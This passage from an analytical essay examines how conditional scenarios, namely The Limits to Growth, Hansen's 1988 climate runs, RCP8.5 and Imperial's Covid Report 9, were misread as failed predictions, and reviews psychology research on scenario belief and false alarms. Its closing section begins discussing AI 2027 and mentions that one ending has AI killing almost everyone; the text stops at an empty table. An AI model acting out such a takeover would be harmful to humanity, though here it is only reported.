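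The report finally came out in July 1980 and concluded that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* reported that Carter set up a Cabinet-level task force under Gus Speth, the chairman of his Council on Environmental Quality, to plan a response. Carter lost the election that November. According to Bunk's *Climate Change Was on the Ballot With Jimmy Carter in 1980*, the council issued another report in Carter's last week in office, urging "immediate action" on carbon dioxide.

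Ronald Reagan had said during the campaign that projections could not account for new technology. His administration later stated that it had disagreed in 1981 with the report's "call for governmental supervision and control", and that its priorities were technological advance and economic expansion. In 1983 Congressman Nicholas Mavroules introduced a resolution asking the executive branch to improve its long-range projections, as the report had recommended, but it did not pass. Reagan declared in his second inaugural address that "there are no limits to growth and human progress" when people are free to follow their dreams. Archivists at the Reagan Library (2021) write that his administration "largely ignored" the report.

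Failed predictions do not easily explain this. Even on the *Forbes* reading of the reserve table, gold was the only one of the eight materials due to run out by 1981. The administration objected to government planning and trusted technology, and it probably would have done so even if nobody had misquoted the table. But Reagan, in his campaign remark, treated a projection as an attempt to foresee the future, so the misreading may have made the report easier to dismiss.

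Lerner and colleagues concluded that both reports had only a limited influence on American policy. They relied mainly on interviews with eight people about events more than thirty years earlier. Most of the eight had worked for environmental organisations, and none is listed as having served in the Reagan administration. Four other people declined to take part. Richard Frandsen, who worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1977 to 2009, said he had never heard of *The Limits to Growth* until the researchers contacted him, so ridicule of the book is unlikely to be why he ignored it.

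### From limits to sustainable development

Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo traced the argument about limits through forty years of United Nations documents. In 1974 the declaration of a UN symposium at Cocoyoc, Mexico, called for meeting basic human needs without violating the planet's "outer limits". Ignacy Sachs, a UN consultant, recalled twenty years later that US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had rejected the whole declaration within days, in a cable three feet long. If Sachs remembered correctly, political opposition to the idea of outer limits was strong even while oil was expensive.

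In 1987 a UN-backed commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, the prime minister of Norway, published *Our Common Future*, which made "sustainable development" the standard phrase. The commission put much of the blame for environmental damage on poverty and called for faster growth in rich and poor countries alike. It accepted the optimistic side of the argument about technology, saying that rich countries could grow by 3% to 4% a year sustainably if they kept shifting towards activities that used less energy and material. That condition was demanding, because at 3.5% a year output doubles every twenty years, so rich countries would have to halve the energy and material used per unit of output in that time just to keep total use level.

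Some of the people behind Global 2000 helped bring about this change. Speth founded the World Resources Institute in 1982 to turn the report's findings into policy, and the institute later supported the Brundtland commission. He told Lerner and colleagues that nearly every problem in the report had since become the subject of a major international agreement. Speth judges the report's influence generously because he supervised it, but his account fits the view that many of the concerns survived. Jonathan Lash, who ran the institute after him, said environmentalists had not rejected the two reports so much as come to see them as "the wrong way to perceive what was happening".

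Governments kept discussing pollution, forests and climate but mostly stopped discussing an end to growth. Before the UN's Rio+20 conference in 2012, delegates talked a lot about "planetary boundaries", a newer version of the limits idea. Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo found that the final declaration left the term out and endorsed economic growth in 23 of its articles.

They attribute the change to falling oil and raw material prices and the pro-market politics of the 1980s, and do not list the misquoted dates as a cause. They are critics of growth, and UN declarations record what governments agreed to say, but not their reasons.

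### Did the book get too much attention?

Lomborg, unlike Bardi, thinks *The Limits to Growth* got far too much attention and sent the world "worrying obsessively about misguided remedies for minor problems". He blames it and similar works for costly paper recycling, the fashion for organic food, campaigns against DDT, China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. Meanwhile, he says, people neglected poverty and air pollution, which he thinks may still kill 135,000 Americans a year.

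He has a point about pollution, since World3's pollution sector covered long-lived poisons and left out smoke, which was killing far more people. But he offers no way to separate the book's influence from the influence of *Silent Spring* and *The Population Bomb*, which came out years earlier, and he cites no evidence that officials in China or India acted because of the book. His own figures also suggest that Americans did not ignore dirty air. He reports that air pollution rules account for 86% to 96% of the social benefits of US environmental regulation, and that regulation has greatly reduced deaths in rich countries.

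Lomborg's most serious charge is that following the book's advice would have left half a billion people in poverty. That is a strong argument against the advice, but it does not show that attention to the book did harm, because, as he accepts, governments did not follow it. Both he and Bardi assume that the book's reputation had a large effect on what governments did, and the interviews by Lerner and colleagues give little support to either.

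### Ridicule, oil prices and institutions

Attention to resource limits had been falling for years before 1989, so ridicule from that year onward cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Cheap oil fits the dates better. Prices dropped after the crisis of 1979, which could ease car buyers' worries about fuel whether or not they had an opinion about World3. In *The Two Limits Debates*, Eastin, Grundmann and Prakash (2010) observe that the small cars of the 1980s gave way to the sport utility vehicles of the 1990s.

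Concern about oil supplies may also have helped revive interest in the book. Bardi traces its return partly to people who feared that world oil production was about to peak, starting with the oil analyst Matthew Simmons in 2000. That was eight years before Turner's paper, so the paper cannot be the only reason citations later rose. Climate change is another reason. Jacobs and Likaj (2022) write that, with a climate and environmental crisis under way, the debate "has returned with a vengeance".

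Eastin and colleagues compare the debates over limits to growth and climate change. Both relied on computer models and alarming scenarios, and the public tended to take the results as more or less accurate predictions. Climate scientists have also faced plenty of scorn, but their research did not fade. Eastin and colleagues point to the difference in institutions. The 1972 project had a single grant of just under a million Deutschmarks, while by 2010 the US government alone was spending about $2 billion a year on climate research, and governments had set up the IPCC and a permanent treaty process. A field with thousands of salaried researchers can survive bad publicity much more easily than one small team.

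Prices also work differently in the two cases. When the price of oil or copper falls after a shortage, people take it as a sign that the problem is over. Carbon dioxide can build up in the air without raising any prices, so there is no later fall in price to reassure people. The debates differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered, but the comparison does make ridicule alone look like a weak explanation.

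Eastin and colleagues also thought alarm had failed as a political strategy, because governments could not agree on a climate treaty at Copenhagen in 2009. They judged this too early, since governments reached an agreement in Paris six years later.

There is some evidence that ridicule did harm. John Dernbach, a law professor, told Lerner and colleagues that Ehrlich's failed predictions about resource prices had damaged the reputation of the 1972 book's authors, who had not made them. Bardi says the journal that published Nordhaus's 1973 attack refused to print a rebuttal, but he names no researcher who gave up the subject and no funder who turned down a project because of the supposed failed predictions. A simple first test of Bardi's explanation would be to sort Knott's 490 articles by year, along with articles from economics journals. If hostile mentions became much more common after 1989,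 and citations fell fastest in the fields where that happened, his explanation would be much stronger.

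## Judging a scenario whose assumptions did not come true

A scenario can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model calculated their consequences incorrectly. It is hard to tell which with World3, because the model calculates population, industry and pollution rather than taking them as inputs. Climate and epidemic models are easier to check because their users enter values such as future emissions or school closure dates. Once the real values are known, anyone with the model can rerun it with them to see what it would have produced.

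### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published early projections of global warming from a three-dimensional climate model, which they ran with three emissions scenarios. Emissions grew exponentially in scenario A, while in scenario C greenhouse gases stopped increasing by 2000. The team called scenario B, which lay between them, "perhaps the most plausible of the three". But in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) told the US Senate that scenario A was "business as usual".

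Ten years later Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, told the House of Representatives that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997. Surface thermometers showed 0.11°C. In his testimony, which the Cato Institute (1998) published, he called the forecast "an astounding failure". His figure came from scenario A, and he did not mention the other two scenarios. Hansen complained in World Watch (2006) that the novelist Michael Crichton had repeated the claim in *State of Fear* and put the error at 300 percent.

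Skeptical Science quotes Michaels's defence that he had chosen the scenario Hansen himself called business as usual. That label does make scenario A a fair target, but the blogger Stephen McIntyre, a critic of Hansen, wrote in Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* that Michaels should have shown B and C. Testing A fairly also requires checking whether greenhouse gases grew as it assumed. Michaels suggested in the same testimony that they had grown more slowly than modellers projected, which was a reason to attribute at least part of the error to the inputs.

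Hansen and Michaels debated in New York that November. According to the transcript, *A public debate on the science of global warming* (Hansen and Michaels, 2000), Hansen said that real emissions had followed scenarios B and C "almost exactly", and that ten years was too short for a conclusive test anyway. Michaels showed scenario A again, as the forecast for a world that did nothing.

### Warming per unit of forcing

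Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found a way to separate the two kinds of error. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by changing the balance between the energy it absorbs and the energy it loses to space. Climate scientists call this change forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. A modeller who expects too much carbon dioxide will get too much forcing and therefore too much warming, even if the model's physics is perfect. So Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming the model and the real world produced for each unit of forcing:

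implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so the result is in degrees of warming per doubling. Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming from 0.6 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warms by 0.2°C with 0.4 watts. Judged by date, the model projected 50% too much warming. But the projected and actual warming were both 0.5°C per watt, or 1.85°C per doubling, so the whole error came from the assumed forcing.

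Roughly half of the error in Hansen's scenario B came from its inputs. From 1988 to 2017 it projected about 54% too much warming, and its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. Part of the remaining error comes from the comparison itself, because the modelled trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference makes modelled trends look about 7% too high.

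They judged the remaining difference small enough to be consistent with observations. This test is fairly lenient because nobody measures total forcing directly. The effect of aerosols (fine particles in the air) is especially uncertain, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) points out, and a wide margin of error makes it easier for a model to pass.

Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, had already reached a similar answer by another route in *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018). He noted that Hansen's model would eventually warm by 4.2°C if carbon dioxide doubled, and that 3.6°C would probably have fitted better. Because scenario B's forcing was 20–30% too high, he also cut its warming trend by 20–30%. This gave 0.20–0.22°C per decade, very close to the observed 0.19–0.21°C. The cut is slightly too large, because undoing an overshoot of 20–30% takes a cut of only 17–23%,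 which gives 0.22–0.23°C.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no change.

| Scenario | Growth of forcing compared with reality | Skill by date | Skill by forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Too slow, and roughly flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

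Of Hansen's three scenarios, scenario C best matches the temperature record, even though the drastic emission cuts it assumed never happened. Its low forcing partly made up for a model that was somewhat too sensitive. Judging the scenarios by temperature alone would therefore make the least realistic one look like the best forecast.

All three runs used the same model, so the last column should show similar scores. C's score is low largely because the method fails when forcing levels off. Oceans take a long time to warm, so temperature keeps rising, and dividing that rise by almost no change in forcing gives a figure that is far too high. In scenario A, forcing grows so fast that temperature lags behind, which makes the model look less sensitive than it is and probably raises its score. B's score is the most informative because its forcing was closest to reality.

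The correction could easily have excused every miss, but it made some models score worse. Across 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, it raised the number consistent with observations from 10 to 14, while the average skill score was 0.69 with or without it. The score of a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. That projection included no greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and it probably responded too strongly because it left out the heat that oceans absorb. The two errors had cancelled out, much as World3's surplus births and deaths did.

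### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The dispute over RCP8.5 is only about its inputs. Researchers published this emissions scenario in 2011 as the highest of four for climate modellers to use. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold, and radiative forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century under RCP8.5.

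McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that RCP8.5 stood at roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy. Most modellers who left out climate policy therefore got lower emissions. The percentile does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening if governments did nothing, because the published scenarios are what researchers chose to model, not a random sample of futures. Yet many papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

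The label was easier to believe in 2011, when global coal use had grown by nearly 50% over the previous decade. In 2017 two researchers argued that a fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely". Defenders replied that total emissions to date were still in line with RCP8.5, and that warming might release extra carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so forcing could be high even if people burned less coal. Annual emissions have since flattened, and for the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle scenarios.

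According to a May 2025 White House executive order on science, federal agencies had used RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario based on "highly unlikely assumptions", even though scientists had warned that presenting it as a likely outcome was misleading (Federal Register, 2025). Hausfather and Peters had given this warning in *Nature* in 2020. Pielke, in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, agreed that RCP8.5 was implausible but thought the order described it badly.

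A year later President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had not admitted this, and it does not write the scenarios. His post turned a reasonable complaint, that an unlikely scenario was being presented as likely, into a claim that a forecast had failed.

Trump was reacting to the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven of them and wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of climate policy, recent emission trends and the falling cost of renewable energy. In their new high scenario, governments roll back existing climate policies and warming reaches about 3.3°C by 2100. The set also no longer includes a scenario that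 keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout. RealClimate (2026) stressed that researchers had planned the replacement for years, because each round of modelling gets its own set.

Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". His co-author Chris Smith said it had not been implausible in 2010, but "we've now made it an implausible future". Both can be right, since an outcome can be unlikely but still possible until people's actions rule it out.

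Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities, though they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. The argument may therefore start again. AEI, an American think tank, quotes climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque as saying the rise in emissions in the new high scenario "seems hard to justify".

The climate models' estimate of 4.3°C of warming was for very high forcing, so it will remain untested if forcing stays much lower.

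### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which used a simulation of millions of individual people to estimate deaths from Covid-19 under various policies. Its estimate was 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any action. The wording was conditional, but it included the word "predict". Briggs, a critic, quotes the report as "in an unmitigated epidemic, we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths".

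Britain locked down later that month. Ferguson then told Parliament that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 with the new measures, as Medical Brief reported. The Daily Wire, an American news site, took this for a drastic revision. Truth or Fiction (2020) called that claim false and reproduced Ferguson's statement that he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without the measures.

Report 9's figure of 500,000 deaths was for a country that did nothing, as the fact-checkers at The Ferret pointed out, so deaths under lockdown could not refute it. Yet by June the epidemiologist Laurent Toubiana was calling it the "most egregious case" of bad modelling, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The Spectator's *The ten worst Covid data failures* listed Report 9 first. The Daily Economy observed that after a year no country had come close to the report's figures for an epidemic without measures.

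AIER, an American free-market institute, made a better criticism by pointing out that the UK had a little over 125,000 confirmed deaths after a year. This was more than Report 9 projected for several packages of measures, even though Britain's measures went further than any of them. Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths was also far too low, whereas most of his critics accused him of overestimating deaths.

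In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues reran a public version of the Imperial model. Report 9 had not modelled the actual lockdown, so they simulated closures, case isolation, household quarantine and general social distancing, starting in late March and lasting 91 days. They varied the basic reproduction number, the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Report 9's mitigation scenarios had used 2.2 and 2.4. The simulation matched British deaths best with a value between 3.0 and 3.5.

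Rice and colleagues say that the model would have produced "a good forecast" with the higher number, but they chose that number after seeing the deaths. They set the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April and acknowledged that other adjustments might have fitted as well. Their result shows that the model could describe the first wave once they had corrected its inputs, but not that Ferguson's team could have forecast it in March. They also wrote that a similar second wave would follow later in 2020 if Britain fully lifted its restrictions. Britain kept some restrictions and still had a second wave under way by October, but many people could have expected one without a model.

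The correction does not support the view that 510,000 was too high, since a virus that spreads more easily would kill more people if nobody acted. Rice and colleagues put mortality at around 1% of those infected. At that rate, 510,000 deaths would require about 51 million infections, while 125,000 deaths imply about 12.5 million, or less than a fifth of the population. If the 1% is about right, the toll was lower mainly because most people had not caught the virus, not because it was much less deadly than Ferguson's team thought.

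Lockdown may not be the only reason so few people caught the virus. AIER also pointed to Sweden, where measures were lighter and deaths were still far below the projections. Sweden is useful evidence because it came closer than Britain to the no-action condition, though it did not meet it, and frightened people can stay at home without an order. The Swedish result suggests that 510,000 deaths was a poor estimate of what would have happened without a lockdown, even if it was a reasonable one for a population that carried on as normal.

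### Warnings that prevent what they describe

Report 9 may have helped to prevent the deaths it described. The Ferret notes that people widely cited it as the reason Britain adopted strict measures. If so, the warning looks wrong because people acted on it. But someone who raised a false alarm could also claim that their warning prevented the harm.

Most of the excess forcing in Hansen's scenario B came from overestimating CFCs, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. To protect that layer, governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a year before Hansen spoke to the Senate. That part of the error therefore should not count against his model, but the protocol's date and purpose show that his warning deserves no credit for the restrictions.

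The weeks before anyone responds are especially useful for judging a scenario that assumes no response, because its assumption still holds. In early March 2020, British cases may have been doubling about every three days, which would multiply them by about a thousand in a month. If Report 9 had overstated how fast the virus spread, cases should have grown more slowly than it assumed, but the later fit by Rice and colleagues suggests they grew faster.

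Once people have acted on a warning, the best evidence of whether it was right comes from places that responded less, or later. If it was right, those places should fare worse, and the harm should return when people relax their precautions. Britain's second wave of Covid fits this pattern, but Sweden's experience fits it less well, at least for how large the warning said the danger was.

Even when a warning works, its author can get too much credit. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the new medium scenario, which assumes current policies. Someone who treats RCP8.5 as what would otherwise have happened can claim that policy and cheaper clean energy have prevented all 1.7°C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster start from the average of the scenarios without climate policy, about 3.5°C, and estimate that progress has prevented roughly 0.7°C. They admit that nobody can know the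 true starting point. But two organisations published estimates of 3.5°C and 3.6°C before the Paris Agreement of 2015, so nobody could have inflated them later to exaggerate the progress.

The Daily Economy similarly accuses Ferguson's team of using its own projections to claim that it saved millions of lives. The complaint has some merit, because subtracting actual deaths from projected deaths gives the number of lives saved only if the projection was right, and that is disputed.

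An author who forecasts only what will happen if people do nothing can say "You acted, so it didn't happen" whatever the outcome. Forecasting what will happen if people do act makes this excuse harder to abuse. Ferguson gave both forecasts, 500,000 deaths without action and 20,000 with it. The excuse is a fair answer to anyone who holds the first figure against him, but it cannot explain the second, because Britain took the measures and had more than six times that many deaths within a year.

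Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* cannot credit the book's advice with preventing a collapse so far, because governments did not adopt the policies in its stabilized run, and population and industry kept growing.

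## How readers interpret scenarios and react to false alarms

Several writers who misreported *The Limits to Growth* turned an uncertain or conditional statement into a definite one. Donella Meadows suspected wishful thinking, but psychologists have produced similar mistakes in people who had no stake in the answer. They have also studied how people respond to a warning that follows a false alarm.

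### Detail makes a story easier to believe

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a well-known experiment with 115 people, including professional forecasters, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because any future with both events includes the suspension.

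Students made the same mistake, rating a specific scenario as more likely than the broader event that includes it. Among 245 students, one group put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2% on average. Another group put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that a plausible cause misleads people because they naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of both happening together. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's age with a different man's heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

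The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many such biases disappear when people work with counts instead of probabilities. Collins treats this argument with some sympathy in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, and Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support it. When they asked for percentages in a version of the heart attack question, 65% of students got it wrong. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did, and the figure fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Readers of a scenario rarely get this kind of help, because they see one story rather than a hundred possible futures to count.

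Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without an explanation of what would cause it. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain how an event might happen, which led them to think of causes. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked them only to imagine it. In one experiment with 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election, those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance. An election between two well-known candidates is very different from a scenario about superhuman AI, so the experiment cannot show how much such a scenario changes its readers' expectations. Such a change is not always a mistake, because someone who had never considered a real danger should think it more likely after seeing how it could happen.

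### The odds of a whole story

Each added step lowers the chance that a whole scenario comes true. The table shows how quickly that chance falls when the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening.

| Number of steps | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Even so, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of the scenario's ten steps are right, so one error is a poor reason to dismiss the rest.

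Each step in a good scenario usually helps bring about the next, so the steps are not independent. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the steps before it have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. However closely the steps are linked, the chance of all ten can't exceed 80%, the chance of the first step.

These figures are for the whole story. Its ending may be more likely than that, because there may be other ways to reach it. For example, the superpowers could have broken off relations without an invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by building scenarios tend to think an outcome is more likely if it follows from a chain of likely steps than if it could come about in many unlikely ways, even when the two outcomes are equally probable. A reader may therefore believe a detailed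 story too readily at first and then, when one step fails, wrongly conclude that its ending can no longer happen.

### Taking a range for a single outcome

Words are a poor way to express a probability. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. "Possible" had two common meanings, about 5% and about 55%. *The Limits to Growth* refers to a "most probable result", and readers may not have agreed on how probable that was.

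Numbers are clearer, but people can mistake what they measure. In an experiment published in 2013, Savelli and Joslyn showed people a forecast of the next day's high temperature and the night's low. A bracket around each showed the range that the temperature had an 80% chance of falling within. Although a prominent key explained this, 36% of participants read a bracket as a definite forecast of how far the temperature would fall overnight, taking its top for the daytime high and its bottom for the night-time low.

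Savelli and Joslyn tried broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the picture, but about as many people misread it each time. When they replaced the picture with text giving the same numbers, 94% understood. Experts make this kind of mistake too. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters thought darker colours on a map of the chance of rain meant more rain. Joslyn and Savelli argue that people make these mistakes because one outcome is easier to think about than many. If so, someone could misread a scenario without wanting to discredit it.

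However, people do not always take a single number literally. People who saw a single forecast temperature expected a wider spread of possible temperatures than those who saw the 80% range. They had presumably learned from years of weather forecasts that the number is often a few degrees off. Few readers have such experience with forecasts of AI or economic collapse.

Hurricane maps lead people to a different mistake, treating the edge of the forecast area as the limit of the danger. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's expected path, but the storm's centre stays inside it only about two-thirds of the time. Medical Xpress (2021) reported an experiment in which students at Colorado State University decided whether to evacuate a town. Most chose to evacuate if the town lay inside the cone and few if it lay outside, with a sharp drop at the edge. With an experimental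 animated display, the share choosing to evacuate fell gradually with distance. A range of years could have a similar effect if readers treat its last year as the end of the danger.

The cone widens because forecasters know less about where the storm will be in three days than in one, but participants in another study tended to think the storm itself was growing, according to PreventionWeb. Showing a set of possible tracks instead reduced this mistake but caused another, because people expected more damage to an oil rig if one of the lines happened to cross it.

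### False alarms in the laboratory

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the main laboratory test of the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The full results are in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014). The researchers analysed answers from 354 of the 388 psychology students they recruited. Each student played a manager deciding whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

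Most of the students had a computer aid that recommended salt when the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold, and half of the students with the aid also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage. Afterwards, the students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Aid recommends salt at | Nights it recommends salt | False alarms, as a share of recommendations | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and percentage |
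|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was slightly lower when false alarms were more common. Averaged over both formats, it was 2.76 with the fewest false alarms and 2.33 with the most. Students who had no aid and saw only a temperature rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.37, about the same as students whose aid gave the most false alarms. However, the test covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates, since more than half of the recommendations were false alarms in every version.

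Even so, people can quickly stop following cautious advice. In an earlier version of the game, where almost 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students abandoned the aid after an average of only three nights.

Adding the percentage raised trust by a quarter of a point overall, but it helped decisions more. When the aid used the best threshold, 20%, the percentage cut the avoidable part of students' expected costs from about $130 a night to $71. Students who saw the percentage also followed the aid's advice more often. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which made the aid less cautious, had no clear effect on trust, decisions or compliance.

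Joslyn and Savelli write that numerical probabilities seem to counteract the effect of false alarms. The table supports this only in part. Trust was higher with percentages at every threshold, but where false alarms were most frequent the gain was just 0.09 points, which could easily be due to chance.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a separate laboratory game. Unqualified advice to take precautions was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because it conveyed false certainty. A forecast that combined advice with probabilities had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the advice did not seem to be an adequate substitute for giving them.

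Stating a probability can also make people too relaxed. In LeClerc's earlier game, the penalty was six times the cost of salt, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least about 17%. Between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. This is a problem for anyone warning of a catastrophe, because the case for precautions may rest on a modest chance of an enormous loss.

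### False alarms and tornadoes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet Americans have not stopped listening to them. Evidence from field studies is mixed on whether false alarms do any harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A typical difference in false alarms between areas (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, so they could only infer that false alarms had made people less responsive to warnings.

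In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm rate lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. But everyone in a county had the same rate, so the study compares only 17 counties, which may have differed in other ways. Only 11% of the households responded, and the simple correlations were very weak.

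People's impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual rate was over 50% in most of the counties.

The larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, they guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action, but those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

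Nearly 58% of people in the survey said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, while 44% said it would make them more critical of it, and some evidently chose both. Their strongest feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did, but here the two agree. The studies suggest that false alarms reduce trust or action somewhat in some settings, but that most people go on responding to warnings.

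### From weather warnings to a single distant risk

These results apply only loosely to warnings about economic collapse or superhuman AI. The students had 60 nights to learn how good the advice was, whereas readers of a long-range forecast may see only one result, decades later. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not happen. That result favours the second forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1, the ratio of 95% to 80%. If both gave the same forecasts for 60 independent events and none happened, the results would favour the second by about 30,000 to 1. It can therefore be quite reasonable to lose faith in a forecaster after many false alarms, but a single missed date usually justifies a much smaller loss of faith.

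Experience also changes how people treat small risks. LeClerc cites evidence that people tend to give a small probability too much weight when someone describes it to them once, but see the event as less likely when they learn about it through repeated experience. People reading about a collapse for the first time would therefore tend to overestimate the risk, while those who have seen several predicted catastrophes fail to happen may discount it, even if different people made the predictions. John Dernbach's remark that Paul Ehrlich's mistakes hurt the reputation of the 1972 book's authors is consistent with doubt spreading from one source to another, whereas most studies of weather warnings look at trust in a single source.

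A tornado warning soon expires, and anyone can then find out whether a tornado touched down, but a missed year for an AI capability may mean only a delay. Even with tornadoes, people disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. Readers who use the second definition may take a missed date as a sign of carelessness or dishonesty, even if the forecaster had called that date unlikely.

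Following a tornado warning usually takes only a few minutes in a basement, so people can easily feel relieved when no tornado comes. Governments or families that had changed their plans for years because of a forecast might feel less grateful when it turned out to be wrong.

Readers' prior beliefs probably matter as well. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, reported a survey of 1,026 Swedes. Only 28.4% expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and typical estimates of its arrival were more than 20 years away. The survey did not test how people react to a forecast or to a change in one. But people who already thought such AI was decades away, or would never come, had little trust in a 2027 date to lose, and could easily take a later revision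 as proof that they had been right.

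## How the year in AI 2027 was reported as a deadline

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the destruction of humanity. AI 2027, the scenario he published with four colleagues in April 2025, has two endings, and AI kills almost everyone in only one of them, in 2030. The (year) 2027 in the title was the single year they thought most likely for AI to overtake people, and their median estimates were later.

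### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. These are the main events, based on the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues and Lifland's summary on AXRP.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
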